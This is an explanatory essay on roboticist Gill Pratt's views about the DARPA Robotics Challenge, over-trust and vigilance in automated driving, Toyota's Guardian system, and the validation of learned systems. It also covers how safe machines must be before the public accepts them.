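# Gill Pratt on the risks of AI and robotics: over-trust, safety testing and military autonomy

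## Gill Pratt's career and his general view of robots

Gill Pratt is a roboticist who managed the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster robots that the US Department of Defense's research agency ran from 2012 to 2015. He now leads the Toyota Research Institute, the carmaker's laboratory for AI and robotics. In interviews, talks and testimony to Congress since 2015, he has argued that people come to trust a good automated system too much, and that learned systems, meaning software trained on data rather than programmed with rules, are very hard to prove safe. He has also argued that the public will demand more of machines than of people, and that humans should, for now, decide when a weapon fires.

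Pratt earned three degrees in electrical engineering and computer science at MIT, the last a doctorate in 1990, and later directed the university's Leg Lab. Thielman (2015), in *Man behind Darpa's robotics challenge*, credits him with inventing the electric series-elastic actuator, which puts a spring between a motor and the joint it drives. The spring lets a limb give a little when it hits something, and its stretch shows how hard the joint is pushing. Pratt then helped found the engineering faculty of Olin College in Massachusetts and worked as a programme manager at DARPA from January 2010 to August 2015. According to Olin College's profile, *Gill Pratt*, he is now Chief Scientist and Executive Fellow for Research of Toyota Motor Corporation, founding chief executive of the Toyota Research Institute, and executive advisor to Toyota Central R&D Labs.

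Pratt speaks as an executive of Toyota, which has a financial stake in these questions. Toyota sells cars that people drive, and warnings about self-driving cars do not hurt that business. The warnings also favor Guardian, Toyota's system that lets a human drive and intervenes only to prevent a crash. The company has a stake in robots too, as the headline of Toyota Research Institute's *Toyota joins race for humanoid robot workers* shows. These interests don't make Pratt wrong, and he had a low opinion of what robots understand before Toyota employed him.

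### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

The contest grew out of the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011. Radiation kept people from going in to vent explosive gas. Dzieza explains in *Behind the scenes at the final DARPA Robotics Challenge* that the robots of the day could not have worked the machinery even if they had got past the stairs, doors and debris. In his slides, *DARPA Robotics Challenge*, Pratt (2014) quoted a study of the accident's first 24 hours, which found moments when minor differences would have stopped it from spiralling. The contest therefore had a narrow aim. Pratt told Pellerin (2015), in *Human-robot Teams Compete June 5 at DARPA Finals*, that he wanted machines for the first day or two of an emergency, not for the clean-up weeks or years later.

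At the trials in December 2013 the robots hung from safety lines, drew power through cables and had half an hour for each task. Pratt had said he would be thrilled if even one team scored half the available points, and four did. The finals, in Pomona, California, on June 5 and 6, 2015, were much harder. Each robot carried its own batteries and had one hour for the whole course:

1. drive a car along a simple path;
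2. get out of the car;
3. open a door and go through it;
4. turn a valve through a full circle;
5. cut a hole in a wall with a power drill;
6. perform a surprise task, such as moving a plug from one socket to another;
7. cross or clear a field of rubble;
8. climb a flight of stairs.

Three teams completed all eight tasks. According to DARPA's published standings, KAIST of South Korea won in 44 minutes 28 seconds, ahead of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in 50:26 and Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue in 55:15.

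Twenty-five teams qualified for the event and 23 competed, as Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015) reports. Pellerin, writing the week before the event, and Thielman, writing the week after, both give the number taking part as 25. Pippine, Strauss and colleagues, who helped to organise the event, give 23 in *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (2017). DARPA's own lists support the lower figure, as two of the qualified teams, Intelligent Pioneer and NEDO-Hydra, are missing from the final standings.

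The most unusual feature of the course was the radio link, which the organisers deliberately degraded. *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*, by IWL, the company that supplied the equipment, describes how. Outdoors, a robot could send its operators video and 3D scans at 300 million bits per second. Once it went through the door, that channel cut out for up to 30 seconds at a time, coming back for only one second between blackouts. The operators' commands travelled over a separate line that stayed open but carried only 9,600 bits per second. The blackouts grew shorter during a run and stopped after 45 minutes, so slow teams finished with a better connection than fast ones.

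Krotkov, Hackett and colleagues (2017), including Pratt, say in the official account, *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, that DARPA used a bad link to encourage supervised autonomy, in which a robot carries out tasks by itself while a human, often remote, sets the goals and makes the hard decisions. In DARPA's example, a robot told to "Open the door" finds the handle, applies the right force and moves its own limbs. In teleoperation, by contrast, the operator dictates each motion and so needs a steady picture of the scene. A single order takes only a few bytes, and the robot can keep following it if the link drops for half a minute. DARPA hoped that by the finals the robots would manage simple orders about as well as a two-year-old child, with people still deciding the sequence of orders.

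They fell slightly short of that goal. Just before the finals, Pratt told reporters that the robots were "mostly puppets with a little bit of smarts in them". He explained to Dzieza that a robot's competence "tends to be brittle or narrow". He said that a robot that can open one type of door fails at another because it has no concept of a door, and that one taught to change a tyre with four bolts does pretty well but fails with five.

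Dzieza also watched IHMC's pilot, John Carff, at work in a garage across the fairground. To turn the valve, Carff took a 3D model of a valve from a library, dragged it over the blurry cloud of points from the robot's sensors, and told the robot to open its claw, raise its arm, grasp and rotate. On the stairs, Carff thought one of the robot's feet had twisted too far to the right, and he repeatedly adjusted the planned footprint before going on. The climb was strong evidence for supervised autonomy. Matt Johnson, one of the team's leaders, thought neither Carff nor the software could have managed the stairs alone, because balancing was too hard for a person to do by hand and the software had misplaced its first step.

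It is less clear that more autonomy brought more points. IWL noticed that the more successful robots tended to send the least data, and took this as a sign of greater autonomy. But IHMC came second, and Johnson said "all the real cognition" was in the garage. MIT Technology Review's *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* compares two other teams. MIT built its robot to act very autonomously, while NimbRo, from the University of Bonn, had nine people controlling its robot during different tasks. Both scored seven points, and NimbRo was 16 minutes faster. A team can also send less data by giving its operators good tools, and Pratt told reporters that half or more of the AI software went into the human interface rather than the robot.

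MIT Technology Review observed that spectators found it hard to tell when a robot was acting by itself and when a person had stepped in. Pratt's later warnings about cars start from the same gap between how capable a machine looks and how capable it is.

Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* (2015) called the contest a failure within a month of the finals. Hawes (2015), in *We can build remote-controlled rescue robots*, was kinder, though he agreed that humans had done all the high-level control. A humanoid may have more than 30 joints and must shift its whole body to push a drill into a wall without toppling over, so most of the teams' effort went into movement and balance. Pratt liked to compare the finals with DARPA's first race for driverless cars in 2004, when the best entry covered about 7 miles of a 150-mile course. Five teams finished the following year's race.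 On Hawes's account, the comparison is a bit generous to the robots, because the car teams started from a machine that engineers had been perfecting for a century and could put their effort into the software that drove it.

### Who watches the road

SAE International, an engineering society, has a standard scale for how much of the driving a car does itself. Much of the argument about self-driving concerns levels 2, 3 and 4 of that scale.

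- **Level 0:** the human does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency.
- **Level 1:** the car either steers or controls its speed, and the human does everything else.
- **Level 2:** the car steers and controls its speed together, but the human must watch the road the whole time and correct any mistake.
- **Level 3:** the car drives itself in certain conditions and the human may stop watching the road, but must take over when the car asks.
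- **Level 4:** the car drives itself within set limits, such as a mapped district or good weather, and no human needs to watch the road or be ready to take over, because the car can bring itself to a safe stop.
- **Level 5:** the car drives itself anywhere and at any time, without help.

The driver of a level 2 car and a Challenge operator are both supervisors, but the driver has much less time. Carff could think at length about a single footstep while the robot stood still, whereas a driver on a motorway may have a second or two.

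### The 2015 forecast

In *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?*, from the summer of the "puppets" remark, Pratt (2015) was far more hopeful about where robots were heading. The title refers to the burst of new animal forms about half a billion years ago, which one theory attributes to the evolution of vision. Pratt thought robots might be close to a similar burst. A blog post, *Robotics someone who ran DARPA's Robotics Challenge looks ahead* (2015), lists the eight trends he relied on. Most are steady gains in hardware, such as computing power, batteries, efficient electronics, wireless links and data storage.

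In Pratt's view, the combination of two newer techniques, deep learning and cloud robotics, would turn steady gains into an explosion. In deep learning, a large neural network learns from examples and generalizes from them. In cloud robotics, robots pool what they learn over the internet. More robots at work produce more examples, which lead to better software, which makes it worth putting still more robots to work. Pratt gave Thielman the example of a cleaning robot that finds an object it cannot identify and asks the other robots. If none of them can help, it asks a person, who explains that the object is a jar of oil and belongs in the cupboard next to the vinegar, and the answer is then available to every robot.

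The essay quantified the advantage in a passage that another blog post, *A robot Cambrian explosion*, reproduces. It said that people communicate at around 10 bits per second and computers at more than a billion, which makes robots about 100 million times faster. The arithmetic is right, but it measures how fast robots can share data, not how fast they can learn from it. A recording from one robot is of limited use to another with different hands. One reader of the post asked how a robot would know what had not worked unless a human told it. A human does tell it in the story of the jar, and the scheme is worthwhile only if a great many robots can use the same answer.

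In the essay, Pratt worried about how robots would affect work. *What a Robot 'Cambrian Explosion' Means* (Hsu) reports that he thought robots might replace large numbers of workers very quickly, and that a robot economy might eventually meet people's demand for goods and services without needing more labour. The result could resemble the music business, with "superstar wages" for a few and little for the rest. He suggested three solutions. People might pay extra for things that humans make or perform, as they do for concert tickets. Everyone might own a robot and live off its work, though somebody would first have to share out the "robot capital". Or people might sell information about their own preferences. *Gill Pratt* (Siegel, 2015) notes that they now give this information to advertisers for free. The last idea looks the weakest, since advertisers value the preferences of people with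 money to spend, and people without wages have little. Pratt gave no date for any of this and thought there was still "reason to embrace" the change.

### The 2026 view

In 2014, Pratt's slides placed the hard part of robotics "between the ears (of the robot)". In April 2026 he told IEEE Spectrum that this part, the robots' "brains", had caught up. The change shows in Toyota's work, where researchers train what they call large behavior models to turn a robot's sensor readings into movements. Pratt told Automotive News, in remarks that the Toyota Research Institute quotes, that nobody hand-codes how the robot should treat each sensor. The model combines parts of its learned skills to handle a situation that may differ from any in its training.

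He also told IEEE Spectrum that current systems have what psychologists call system one, which is fast, reflexive pattern matching, but still lack system two, the slow reasoning that imagines outcomes before acting. He saw this as a large gap. One of the four "big ideas" in the 2015 essay was already called "Learning from Imagination".

This is compatible with Pratt's claim that a learned model can handle situations it never met in training, if the new situation is close enough to the old ones. A robot that has practised on many cups and many shelves can put an unfamiliar cup on an unfamiliar shelf without working anything out. It struggles when the right action depends on a consequence that nothing in its training resembles, and a system that only matches patterns gives no sign that it can't handle such a case. The five-bolt wheel of 2015 is a crude version of the same problem.

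Many AI researchers would reply that learned models do reason once they are large enough and have had the right training. Language models now work through long chains of intermediate steps, test them and correct mistakes before answering, which looks much more like system two than reflex. A robot maker can use such a model for planning and a faster one for movement. Pratt's claim is therefore too strong as a statement about AI in general. It holds up better for the models that move a robot's limbs, because a sound plan in words ("clear the table, then wipe it") does not show whether a particular stack of plates will slide.

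Robots' physical skills have improved quickly. Scientific American interviewed Benjie Holson, who had proposed a "Humanoid Olympics" of deliberately hard everyday tasks and expected the most difficult to take a year or a year and a half. Robots did almost all of them in the first three months, and Holson has since set harder ones. This counts against the view that humanoids aren't making progress, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning, since Holson had announced the tasks in advance and a team could train for each one.

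In April 2026 Pratt also warned that if companies promise too much for humanoids and the robots then disappoint, confidence in the whole field could collapse. He wanted the press and academics to temper the excitement. Toyota Research Institute's notice of the interview, *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up*, lists limited data as a further obstacle. That seems at odds with the 2015 essay, in which Pratt expected robots to supply each other with abundant experience. This sharing cannot start until a great many robots are at work, and until it starts there is less reason to buy them.

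Brooke (2023), in *Toyota's Advanced R&D Puts Humans First*, reports Pratt's view that society had become "much less naive about technology, and much more skeptical", and traces much of this change to the car industry's overhyped early promises about self-driving vehicles. On the same occasion, Pratt joked about students using ChatGPT to write their term papers, and said that even the jokes reflected anxiety about the technology's "dual nature of good and evil".

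Toyota has its own humanoid programme to protect, and since it is not promising robots next year, it loses nothing by asking its rivals to stop making such promises. Still, people without that interest have similar doubts. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) acknowledges that humanoids have improved vastly in a decade, but suggests that widespread use may require going back to the fundamentals.

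## Why people come to trust automation too much

In a January 2017 talk at CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas, Pratt explained why fully self-driving cars were further off than the displays around him suggested. Much of the talk, which Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017) reproduces in full, was about the people inside the cars. He worried about over-trust, which means believing an automated system is more capable than it is, and so failing to watch it or be ready to take over. He thought improving the system could make over-trust worse.

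In Ackerman's interview *Toyota's Gill Pratt on Self-Driving Cars and the Reality of Full Autonomy*, Pratt compared drivers to someone who expects good weather forever because the last two days were fine. A driver whose car has not needed help for months concludes that it never will. "The better we do, the worse the over-trust problem could become," Pratt said. A better car goes longer between hand-offs, when it passes control back to the human, so its driver has more reason to feel confident and less practice at taking over.

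Pratt added that people judge a machine as if it were a person. A human who steers smoothly through heavy traffic can almost certainly understand a police officer's hand signals, but a car that steers just as well may not. Drivers who notice only some of what a car does can therefore trust it too little as well as too much.

Pratt then discussed a separate problem, that a driver may know the car needs watching and still be unable to keep watching it. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, the decline in a person's ability to notice rare events the longer they monitor for them.

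### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, the operators had extensive training and every reason to try hard, but they missed more submarines as a watch went on.

Mackworth reproduced the job in a laboratory and published the results in 1948. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a 6-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface, one step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, which the participant had to report. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour rest in between. Shalev gives 12 skips in 20 minutes, whereas Millisecond's *Macworth Clock Vigilance Test* (2011), the manual for a computerised version,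 gives 12 per half-hour. Both may be right, since a version from 2000 put all 12 into the first 20 minutes of each half-hour.

Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. A half-hour break restored it completely.

Pratt had his audience try the clock for 20 seconds, clapping at each double jump, then asked how well they thought they would do for two hours. He told them that performance falls "in proportion to how long you do it", which is not quite what the research shows. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 vigilance studies and found that when the signal did not move, the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Moving signals, such as Mackworth's pointer, produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. A two-hour drive is therefore not four times as bad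 as a half-hour one, but a short drive offers less protection than Pratt implied, because at least half of the eventual loss comes in the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth's clock test resembles only some of the failures that worried Pratt. At level 2, where the driver must watch the road the whole time, the car may fail to detect debris ahead. The driver then has to spot it without any prompt, much as Mackworth's participants had to spot a silent skip. But in the hand-off Pratt described to Ackerman, the car went "beep beep beep", and a loud alarm is hard to miss, even for someone who has stopped paying attention. The danger then depends on how quickly the driver can work out what is going on. For that, Pratt relied on other research, which found that people take longer to re-orient the longer they have been disengaged.

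The signals in the laboratory were also far more frequent. Mackworth's pointer skipped about 24 times an hour. A car that needs help once in 200,000 miles, at an average of 30 mph, needs it once in about 6,700 hours, which makes the event some 160,000 times rarer. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect rarer signals less reliably, so the laboratory work is consistent with what Pratt suggested. It doesn't show how badly a driver would do after ten years in which the car never needed help.

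Psychologists still disagree about what exactly declines when vigilance drops. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, discusses three possibilities: observers get worse at telling a signal from the background, they become more reluctant to report a signal they are unsure of, or their attention lapses for a while. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, report that the most recent studies support the second and third better than the first. Their example of a vigilance task is driving down a long, straight highway with little traffic, the sort of road that suits a level 2 system best.

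The cameras that some cars use to monitor drivers can detect a driver who looks away. They will have more trouble detecting one who watches the road while thinking about something else, or who sees something odd ahead and assumes the car is dealing with it. This last problem is very close to over-trust. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that observers may become reluctant to report signals because they have learned how rare the signals are. Pratt thinks drivers learn from uneventful miles in roughly the same way.

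### The arithmetic of a hand-off

A level 3 car, whose driver may stop watching the road, must recognise every situation that calls for a warning and warn the driver early enough. Pratt illustrated the need for early warning with a driver who takes 15 seconds to put down a book and take over. At 65 mph a car travels about 95 feet a second, so it must detect trouble about 1,430 feet ahead, which Pratt rounded to 1,500 feet, or five football fields. He told Ackerman that lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, still produced too few points to match human vision at long range.

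The car could brake while the driver gets ready, which would shorten the distance. But better sensors and lower speeds don't help with a hazard that did not exist 15 seconds earlier, such as a driver who suddenly changes lanes. And a car that can always stop safely without help is already at level 4. This helps explain why Pratt thought level 3 might be as hard to achieve as level 4.

His other example, which Pratt called "in some ways" the worst case, was a car that needs its driver to take over once every 200,000 miles, owned by someone who keeps it for 100,000. Owners would average half a takeover request each. If requests come at random, about 61% of owners would never get one (e^−0.5), 30% would get exactly one and 9% would get more. About 79% of all requests would go to owners who had never had one in that car. Requests would probably cluster on certain roads and in bad weather, in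 which case more than 61% of owners would never get one.

### Does a better car crash more often?

Pratt's paradox concerns how ready the driver is. It doesn't follow that the total number of crashes goes up, because the number of crashes also depends on how often the driver has to do anything:

crashes per mile = hand-offs per mile × chance that the driver fails

The figures in this table are invented, to show how the two factors interact.

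| Car and driver | Miles between hand-offs | Driver fails | Miles between crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor car, alert driver | 1,000 | 1% | 100,000 |
| Better car, driver a little less ready | 10,000 | 5% | 200,000 |
| Better car, driver much less ready | 10,000 | 20% | 50,000 |
| Pratt's car, driver fails half the time | 200,000 | 50% | 400,000 |
| Pratt's car, driver always fails | 200,000 | 100% | 200,000 |

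Making hand-offs ten times rarer reduces crashes unless the driver becomes more than ten times as likely to fail. In the third row the driver has become 20 times as likely to fail, and the better car crashes twice as often as the poor one. The paradox can therefore produce more crashes, but only up to a point, because nobody can fail more than 100% of the time. A driver who starts out failing 1% of the time can become at most 100 times as likely to fail, so once hand-offs are more than 100 times rarer, the improved car is safer even if its driver is asleep. The most dangerous car is more likely to be a moderately good one than the one in Pratt's example.

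The hypothetical car compares much less favorably with ordinary human driving. In a talk, Ride AI's *Developing Intelligent Machines for a Human-Centric Future* (2025), Pratt said that Americans drive 100 million miles between fatalities, which he called "incredibly good". His car would make 500 requests over that distance. To match human drivers, it could cause at most one death per 500 requests, even if it never killed anyone in any other way. Suppose that one failed hand-off in 50 is fatal (another invented figure). The driver could then fail at most one time in ten, which would be hard for someone facing the first request in years.

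The real standard is even stricter, for two reasons. The formula leaves out dangers that the car doesn't detect and so can't warn the driver about. Also, as Pratt told Ackerman, "not all miles are the same." Most are easy enough to drive while daydreaming, and the car will tend to hand over control on the ones that aren't. I think the paradox is therefore still a reason to doubt that a nearly perfect car with a human backup is as safe as a human driver, but it is a weak reason to prefer a car that needs more help to one that needs less.

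### Guardian and Chauffeur

Pratt's remedy is Guardian, a system that watches over the human driver instead of relying on the driver to watch over it. Toyota's Chauffeur system does the driving itself. In 2017 Pratt said that the two used basically the same software for perceiving the road and planning. Guardian takes control far less often.

Guardian is meant to give people and machines the jobs that suit them. A machine doesn't get bored, while a person is much better at guessing what another driver or a pedestrian is about to do. Guardian also has to meet a lower standard, since it doesn't need to handle every road in all weathers. If it misses a danger, the driver is still driving and is no worse off than in an ordinary car, unless the driver has come to rely on it. Guardian could also do harm by braking or swerving when nothing is wrong.

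By 2019 Toyota Research Institute was putting most of its effort into Guardian. Its *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* (2019) compares the mechanism, "blended envelope control", to the controls of a modern fighter jet. The pilot moves the stick, and a computer carries out the pilot's intention while keeping the aircraft within safe limits. In the car, the driver feels fully in control most of the time. Near the safe limits, the system starts nudging the car back, blending its corrections with the driver's steering instead of overriding it. In one test, the engineers used a soft dummy car on a closed track to recreate a three-car crash that their research vehicle had recorded on Interstate 80. Guardian's best option was to accelerate out of the way.

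People could over-trust Guardian too. *Autonocast #23*, a blogger's summary of a podcast interview with Pratt from October 2017, criticizes the hosts for never pressing him on risk compensation, the tendency to behave less carefully when one feels protected. The criticism is fair, and Pratt's 2019 talk strengthens it. He said that on a slalom course with Guardian on, "you never clip a cone", whatever the driver does with the controls, which gives drivers who believe him a reason to take bends faster.

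Guardian's smoothness might make this worse. If drivers can't feel where their own steering ends and the machine's begins, they may credit themselves with skill they don't have and learn nothing about Guardian's limits. On the podcast, Pratt asked whether the steering wheel should turn by itself in an emergency, or whether the car should disconnect the wheel, steer itself and signal to the driver that it has done so. Either would at least let the driver know that the car had intervened.

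Still, over-trust looks less dangerous with Guardian than in a car that drives itself, because the Guardian driver is always steering and has much less opportunity to stop paying attention. Also, if Guardian prevented four crashes in five, drivers would have to get into five times as many dangerous situations to cancel the benefit. Slightly faster cornering is unlikely to do that, but reading messages at the wheel might. A driver who did so would be using Guardian as a Chauffeur, which Toyota did not design it to be.

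### Keeping drivers alert and informed

For cars that need supervision, Pratt tentatively suggested giving the driver a mild secondary task, saying, "We're not sure, but we aim to find out." He pointed to long-haul truck drivers, who talk on two-way radios, look out for speed traps and have good safety records. Yui, the software agent in a Toyota concept car, might give drivers a similar task by talking with them. Pratt excluded texting and acknowledged that experts disagreed.

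The truck drivers are weak evidence because they are professionals and they are steering, which keeps them busier than someone watching a car steer. Mackworth's own experiment is a closer test, with mixed results. Shalev reports that participants who also had to wait for a telephone message did worse overall, though they improved sharply when the message came and urged them to try harder. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. An occasional break in the monotony seems to help more than a continuous extra burden. Pratt's word "mild" also matters because *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites work by Loeb and colleagues in which extra mental demands helped only up to a rather low level and then made performance worse.

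The institute kept working on driver engagement. The Robot Report's *Toyota Research Institute emphasizes safety of AI-assisted driving* (2023) describes computer models of drivers' awareness and intentions, and an AI coach that talks to people as they drive a simulated racetrack. Reporters who tried the prototypes saw demonstrations but got no measurements of how long a driver stays alert. Coaching someone through demanding driving is also a different problem from keeping a bored person alert while they supervise an automated car.

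Pratt also wanted carmakers to teach consumers what a system can do "but most importantly, what it can't do". He particularly disliked the phrase "full autonomy", which could describe a car alone in a dedicated lane or one driving through Rome's worst traffic in the rain. He also complained that people often called level 2 systems level 3, which is dangerous because it implies that drivers can stop watching the road when they can't.

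Clearer names should reduce false beliefs, but they will do less to keep drivers attentive. In another version of Mackworth's test, participants also watched a display of an aircraft and learned in advance that skips would be more frequent when it entered a danger zone. Shalev reports that this had no effect on performance. A dealer's warning may also lose force after years of uneventful driving. The effects of practice might last longer than those of advice. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals did better afterwards, even when signals became rare. For cars, that would suggest rehearsing hand-offs in a simulator, though the benefit of a few sessions may not last through a decade without a takeover request.

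### Help from a distance

In 2017 Ackerman asked Pratt what a car should do if its driver can't take over. Pratt was doubtful about passing control to a remote driver in a call centre, which would require a working internet connection, no hackers and no natural disaster. Above all, a person would have to "suddenly wake up", understand the situation and respond correctly, and he said people are very bad at this. He thought it might be very difficult, though not impossible. By April 2026 he was telling IEEE Spectrum that human backup makes automated cars good enough.

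The two remarks are consistent, despite the apparent reversal, if the human backup does a different job in each. A remote driver who takes over at 65 mph has the same few seconds to react as a driver in the car, but with delayed video and no feel for the road. A remote adviser helps a car that has already stopped, perhaps behind a badly parked lorry, and so has time to look around, think, and tell it to pass on the left. Pratt promoted this second arrangement, called supervised autonomy, at DARPA. At Ride AI he described a much older version, in which Toyota's early looms raised a flag when a thread broke so that one worker could mind many machines.

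Remote help also avoids part of the over-trust paradox. Suppose each car in a fleet of 10,000 drives 100 miles a day and needs help once in 200,000 miles. A private owner might never get a request for help, but the fleet's call centre would get five a day, which would keep its staff in practice.

Pratt seems to have become more optimistic about the cars. In 2025 he said that automation was finally learning to predict what pedestrians and other drivers will do. A car that can do this should get into fewer emergencies that it can't handle alone. His view of people hasn't obviously changed, and the 2026 remark doesn't imply that he thinks a remote driver can rescue a speeding car.

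Some of his 2017 objections also apply to stopped cars. He said many highways in New Jersey, where he grew up, have nowhere to pull over, and he asked what a car should do in a tunnel with no side lane. A network failure or natural disaster could leave hundreds of cars waiting for advice at once, some of them in places like these.

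## Testing learned systems and deciding how safe is safe enough

A car can call for help only if its software detects that something is wrong. Testing whether it does is part of validation, which means gathering evidence that a system is safe enough in the conditions it will meet. Pratt told Ackerman that testing was the biggest part of his institute's work.

A programmer can read and check another programmer's rule for stop signs, but a deep learning network has no such rule to read, and its training doesn't guarantee good answers for inputs that were not in its training data. There are also too many possible inputs to check individually. The number of possible black-and-white images with a million pixels and 256 shades of grey has about 2.4 million digits. Most of those images are static, but a test fleet will only ever see a tiny fraction of the rest. A company can retrain the network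 on whatever went wrong after a crash, but Pratt compared this to plugging one leak in a very big dam.

In *The Masterminds Behind Toyota’s Self-Driving Cars*, Pratt gave Ross the example of a driver who expects a mother holding a child's hand at a red light to wait, but is much less sure about two teenagers with skateboards. The driver knows what being a teenager is like, without having studied 100,000 of them. A network could learn the same distinction from examples if somebody thought of collecting them, so validation has to find the cases that nobody thought of.

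### The trillion-mile challenge

At CES in January 2016, Pratt quantified the problem using Toyota's fleet. Toyota sells about 10 million vehicles a year, and each lasts about 10 years and covers about 10,000 miles a year. That makes roughly 100 million Toyotas in service, driving a trillion miles a year, as WardsAuto (2016) reports. Ross's interview gives the product as 10 to the 10th, a slip for 10 to the 12th. The best test fleets had driven millions of miles, so Pratt wanted reliability "a million times better". He estimated, to within a factor of ten, that all the world's cars together drive 10 trillion miles a year.

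In a talk that April, reproduced in Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt Delivers Keynote at 2016 GPU Technology Conference* (2016), he said that over those trillion miles Toyota's cars should make at most a handful of mistakes that injure or kill anyone, because a few such defects can threaten a carmaker's existence. This is much stricter than matching human drivers, and Pratt never asked Congress for anything like it. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* gives the American death rate in 2013 as 1.09 per 100 million miles, which comes to 10,900 deaths over a trillion miles. Cars that caused five deaths over that distance would be about 2,200 times as safe.

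Road tests are even weaker evidence when the miles are easy. Suppose a car meets a dangerous situation once in 100,000 miles and makes a fatal mistake in one of every 1,000 such situations (both figures are invented). It causes one death per 100 million miles, about the same as a human driver. If its maker tests it in quiet suburbs where such situations are ten times rarer, it looks ten times safer, but not all its customers will live in quiet suburbs. Even if only one mile in a thousand is hard, Toyota's customers drive a billion hard miles a year.

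California required companies testing automated cars in the state to report their disengagements, the occasions when the system gives up control or the test driver takes over, and the public could see the counts. At a hearing on February 14, 2017, recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Self-Driving Cars* (2018), Pratt said this created a "perverse incentive" to avoid difficult tests and so get a better score. His written statement, which the committee printed in full, adds that to find a system's weaknesses, good engineers often push it until it breaks.

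Michael Ableson of General Motors disagreed, saying that his company was testing in a very difficult environment and making the data public anyway. That shows one company could resist the incentive, though the incentive may still be real. But Pratt didn't name any company that had given in to it, and Toyota, which did most of its testing in Michigan because it preferred the regulations there, had its own reason to dislike California's rules. Pratt was still right about the number of takeovers, because it depends on the software, the route and how nervous the test driver is, and a reader can't separate these. Reporting the conditions of each takeover would help, though it would mean more paperwork for the companies.

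### Simulation, proof and cars that explain themselves

Pratt planned to combine road tests with simulation and mathematical proof. He told Congress that millions of test miles were necessary but probably not sufficient, and that developers would need billions. Simulation could supply them, and he wanted regulators to count simulated miles the same as real ones if there was good evidence that the simulator was valid.

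Toyota was interested in simulating only difficult driving. A simulator can run storms, near misses and encounters with drivers who have road rage all day without hurting anyone. Engineers can also replay recorded drives after each software change to check that the new version still handles what the old one could. Toyota also had a simulator the size of several football fields, with a real car inside a moving dome, where it could test how people react if Guardian pulls the steering wheel back during a skid.

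Engineers have the least real data about the events they most want to simulate. Pratt quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks: "Simulations are doomed to succeed." Toyota checked its simulator against physical tests, but it could rarely stage an encounter with a reckless driver, because half the time the cars would crash. People are especially hard to model. Pratt thought statistical models could predict them to some extent, much as drivers at a four-way stop predict each other. But if the simulated drivers are more polite than real ones, every one of a billion simulated miles will contain that error.

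The proofs would come from formal methods, in which engineers describe a system mathematically and prove that certain things can't happen. For example, they might prove that a car which keeps a certain distance never hits the car in front, provided that neither car brakes harder than a stated amount and the sensors measure the gap correctly. Such a proof covers infinitely many situations at once, which no amount of driving can do. Pratt conceded that this was very hard at present, and his institute was trying to combine proof with simulation. The condition about the sensors is a problem for learned systems, because nobody can define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. It's therefore unclear what engineers should prove about the network that has to recognise one.

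Toyota also paid for research on what to do after something goes wrong. Pratt expected automated cars to keep precise logs of every crash, but a log of what a network did doesn't show why it did it. "The Car Can Explain", a project under Gerald Sussman at MIT, aimed to make cars explain their actions unambiguously so that people could audit them. "We can't trust what we don't understand," Pratt said at CES. A good explanation would help a court assign blame and help engineers fix the right fault, but it would do less for validation because it concerns a failure that has already happened. A Stanford project, "Uncertainty on Uncertainty", came closer to the central problem. It tried to teach cars to respond safely to things their designers hadn't anticipated, such as debris falling off a truck and breaking apart.

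### The safety factor

Even if all of this worked and Toyota knew exactly how safe its car was, it still wouldn't know whether that was safe enough. Nidhi Kalra of the research institute RAND, who co-wrote *Driving to Safety*, told the House hearing that nobody knew what test an automated car should take or what the passing grade should be.

About 35,000 people a year were dying on American roads. In his 2017 CES talk, which Toyota Research Institute published, Pratt asked whether the public would accept the same number of deaths caused by machines in return for convenience, less traffic and a cleaner environment. He said that perhaps it should, rationally, but he didn't think it would, emotionally. He also asked about half as many deaths, 17,500. He left that question open at CES but answered "probably still no" in his written testimony the next month. When a congressman asked him how safe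 was safe enough, he considered a reduction of one death, to 34,999, and thought the public might reject that too.

He concluded that machines might have to be safer than humans by some multiple, a safety factor, before people accept them. He didn't know how large it should be, and said that government and the people affected should decide, not technologists. That seems right in principle, since pedestrians share the risk without having chosen it, but companies make much of the decision themselves. Ableson told the same hearing that GM would remove its test drivers once it had enough data to convince itself that it was ready.

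Pratt attributed the safety factor to empathy. When a human driver crashes, other drivers think they could have made the same mistake, but nobody thinks this about a machine. He told Ross that this was "a speculation on our part", and some of his evidence doesn't fit it very well. He compared the likely reaction to crashes by automated cars to the public's exaggerated fear of plane crashes, but planes have human pilots. People may fear flying because they aren't in control or because so many passengers die at once, and only the first reason applies to an automated car.

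His experience at the DARPA Robotics Challenge fits even less well. He had expected the robots to frighten spectators, but when one fell over they were distressed. He told Defense One, in *Here’s What The Military’s Top Roboticist Is Afraid Of*, that a woman at a press briefing had asked, almost in tears, whether the MIT robot was OK. So people can feel great sympathy for a machine that makes a mistake, but the MIT robot had damaged only itself. A robot falling on somebody would have been a better test of Pratt's claim, and that did not happen.

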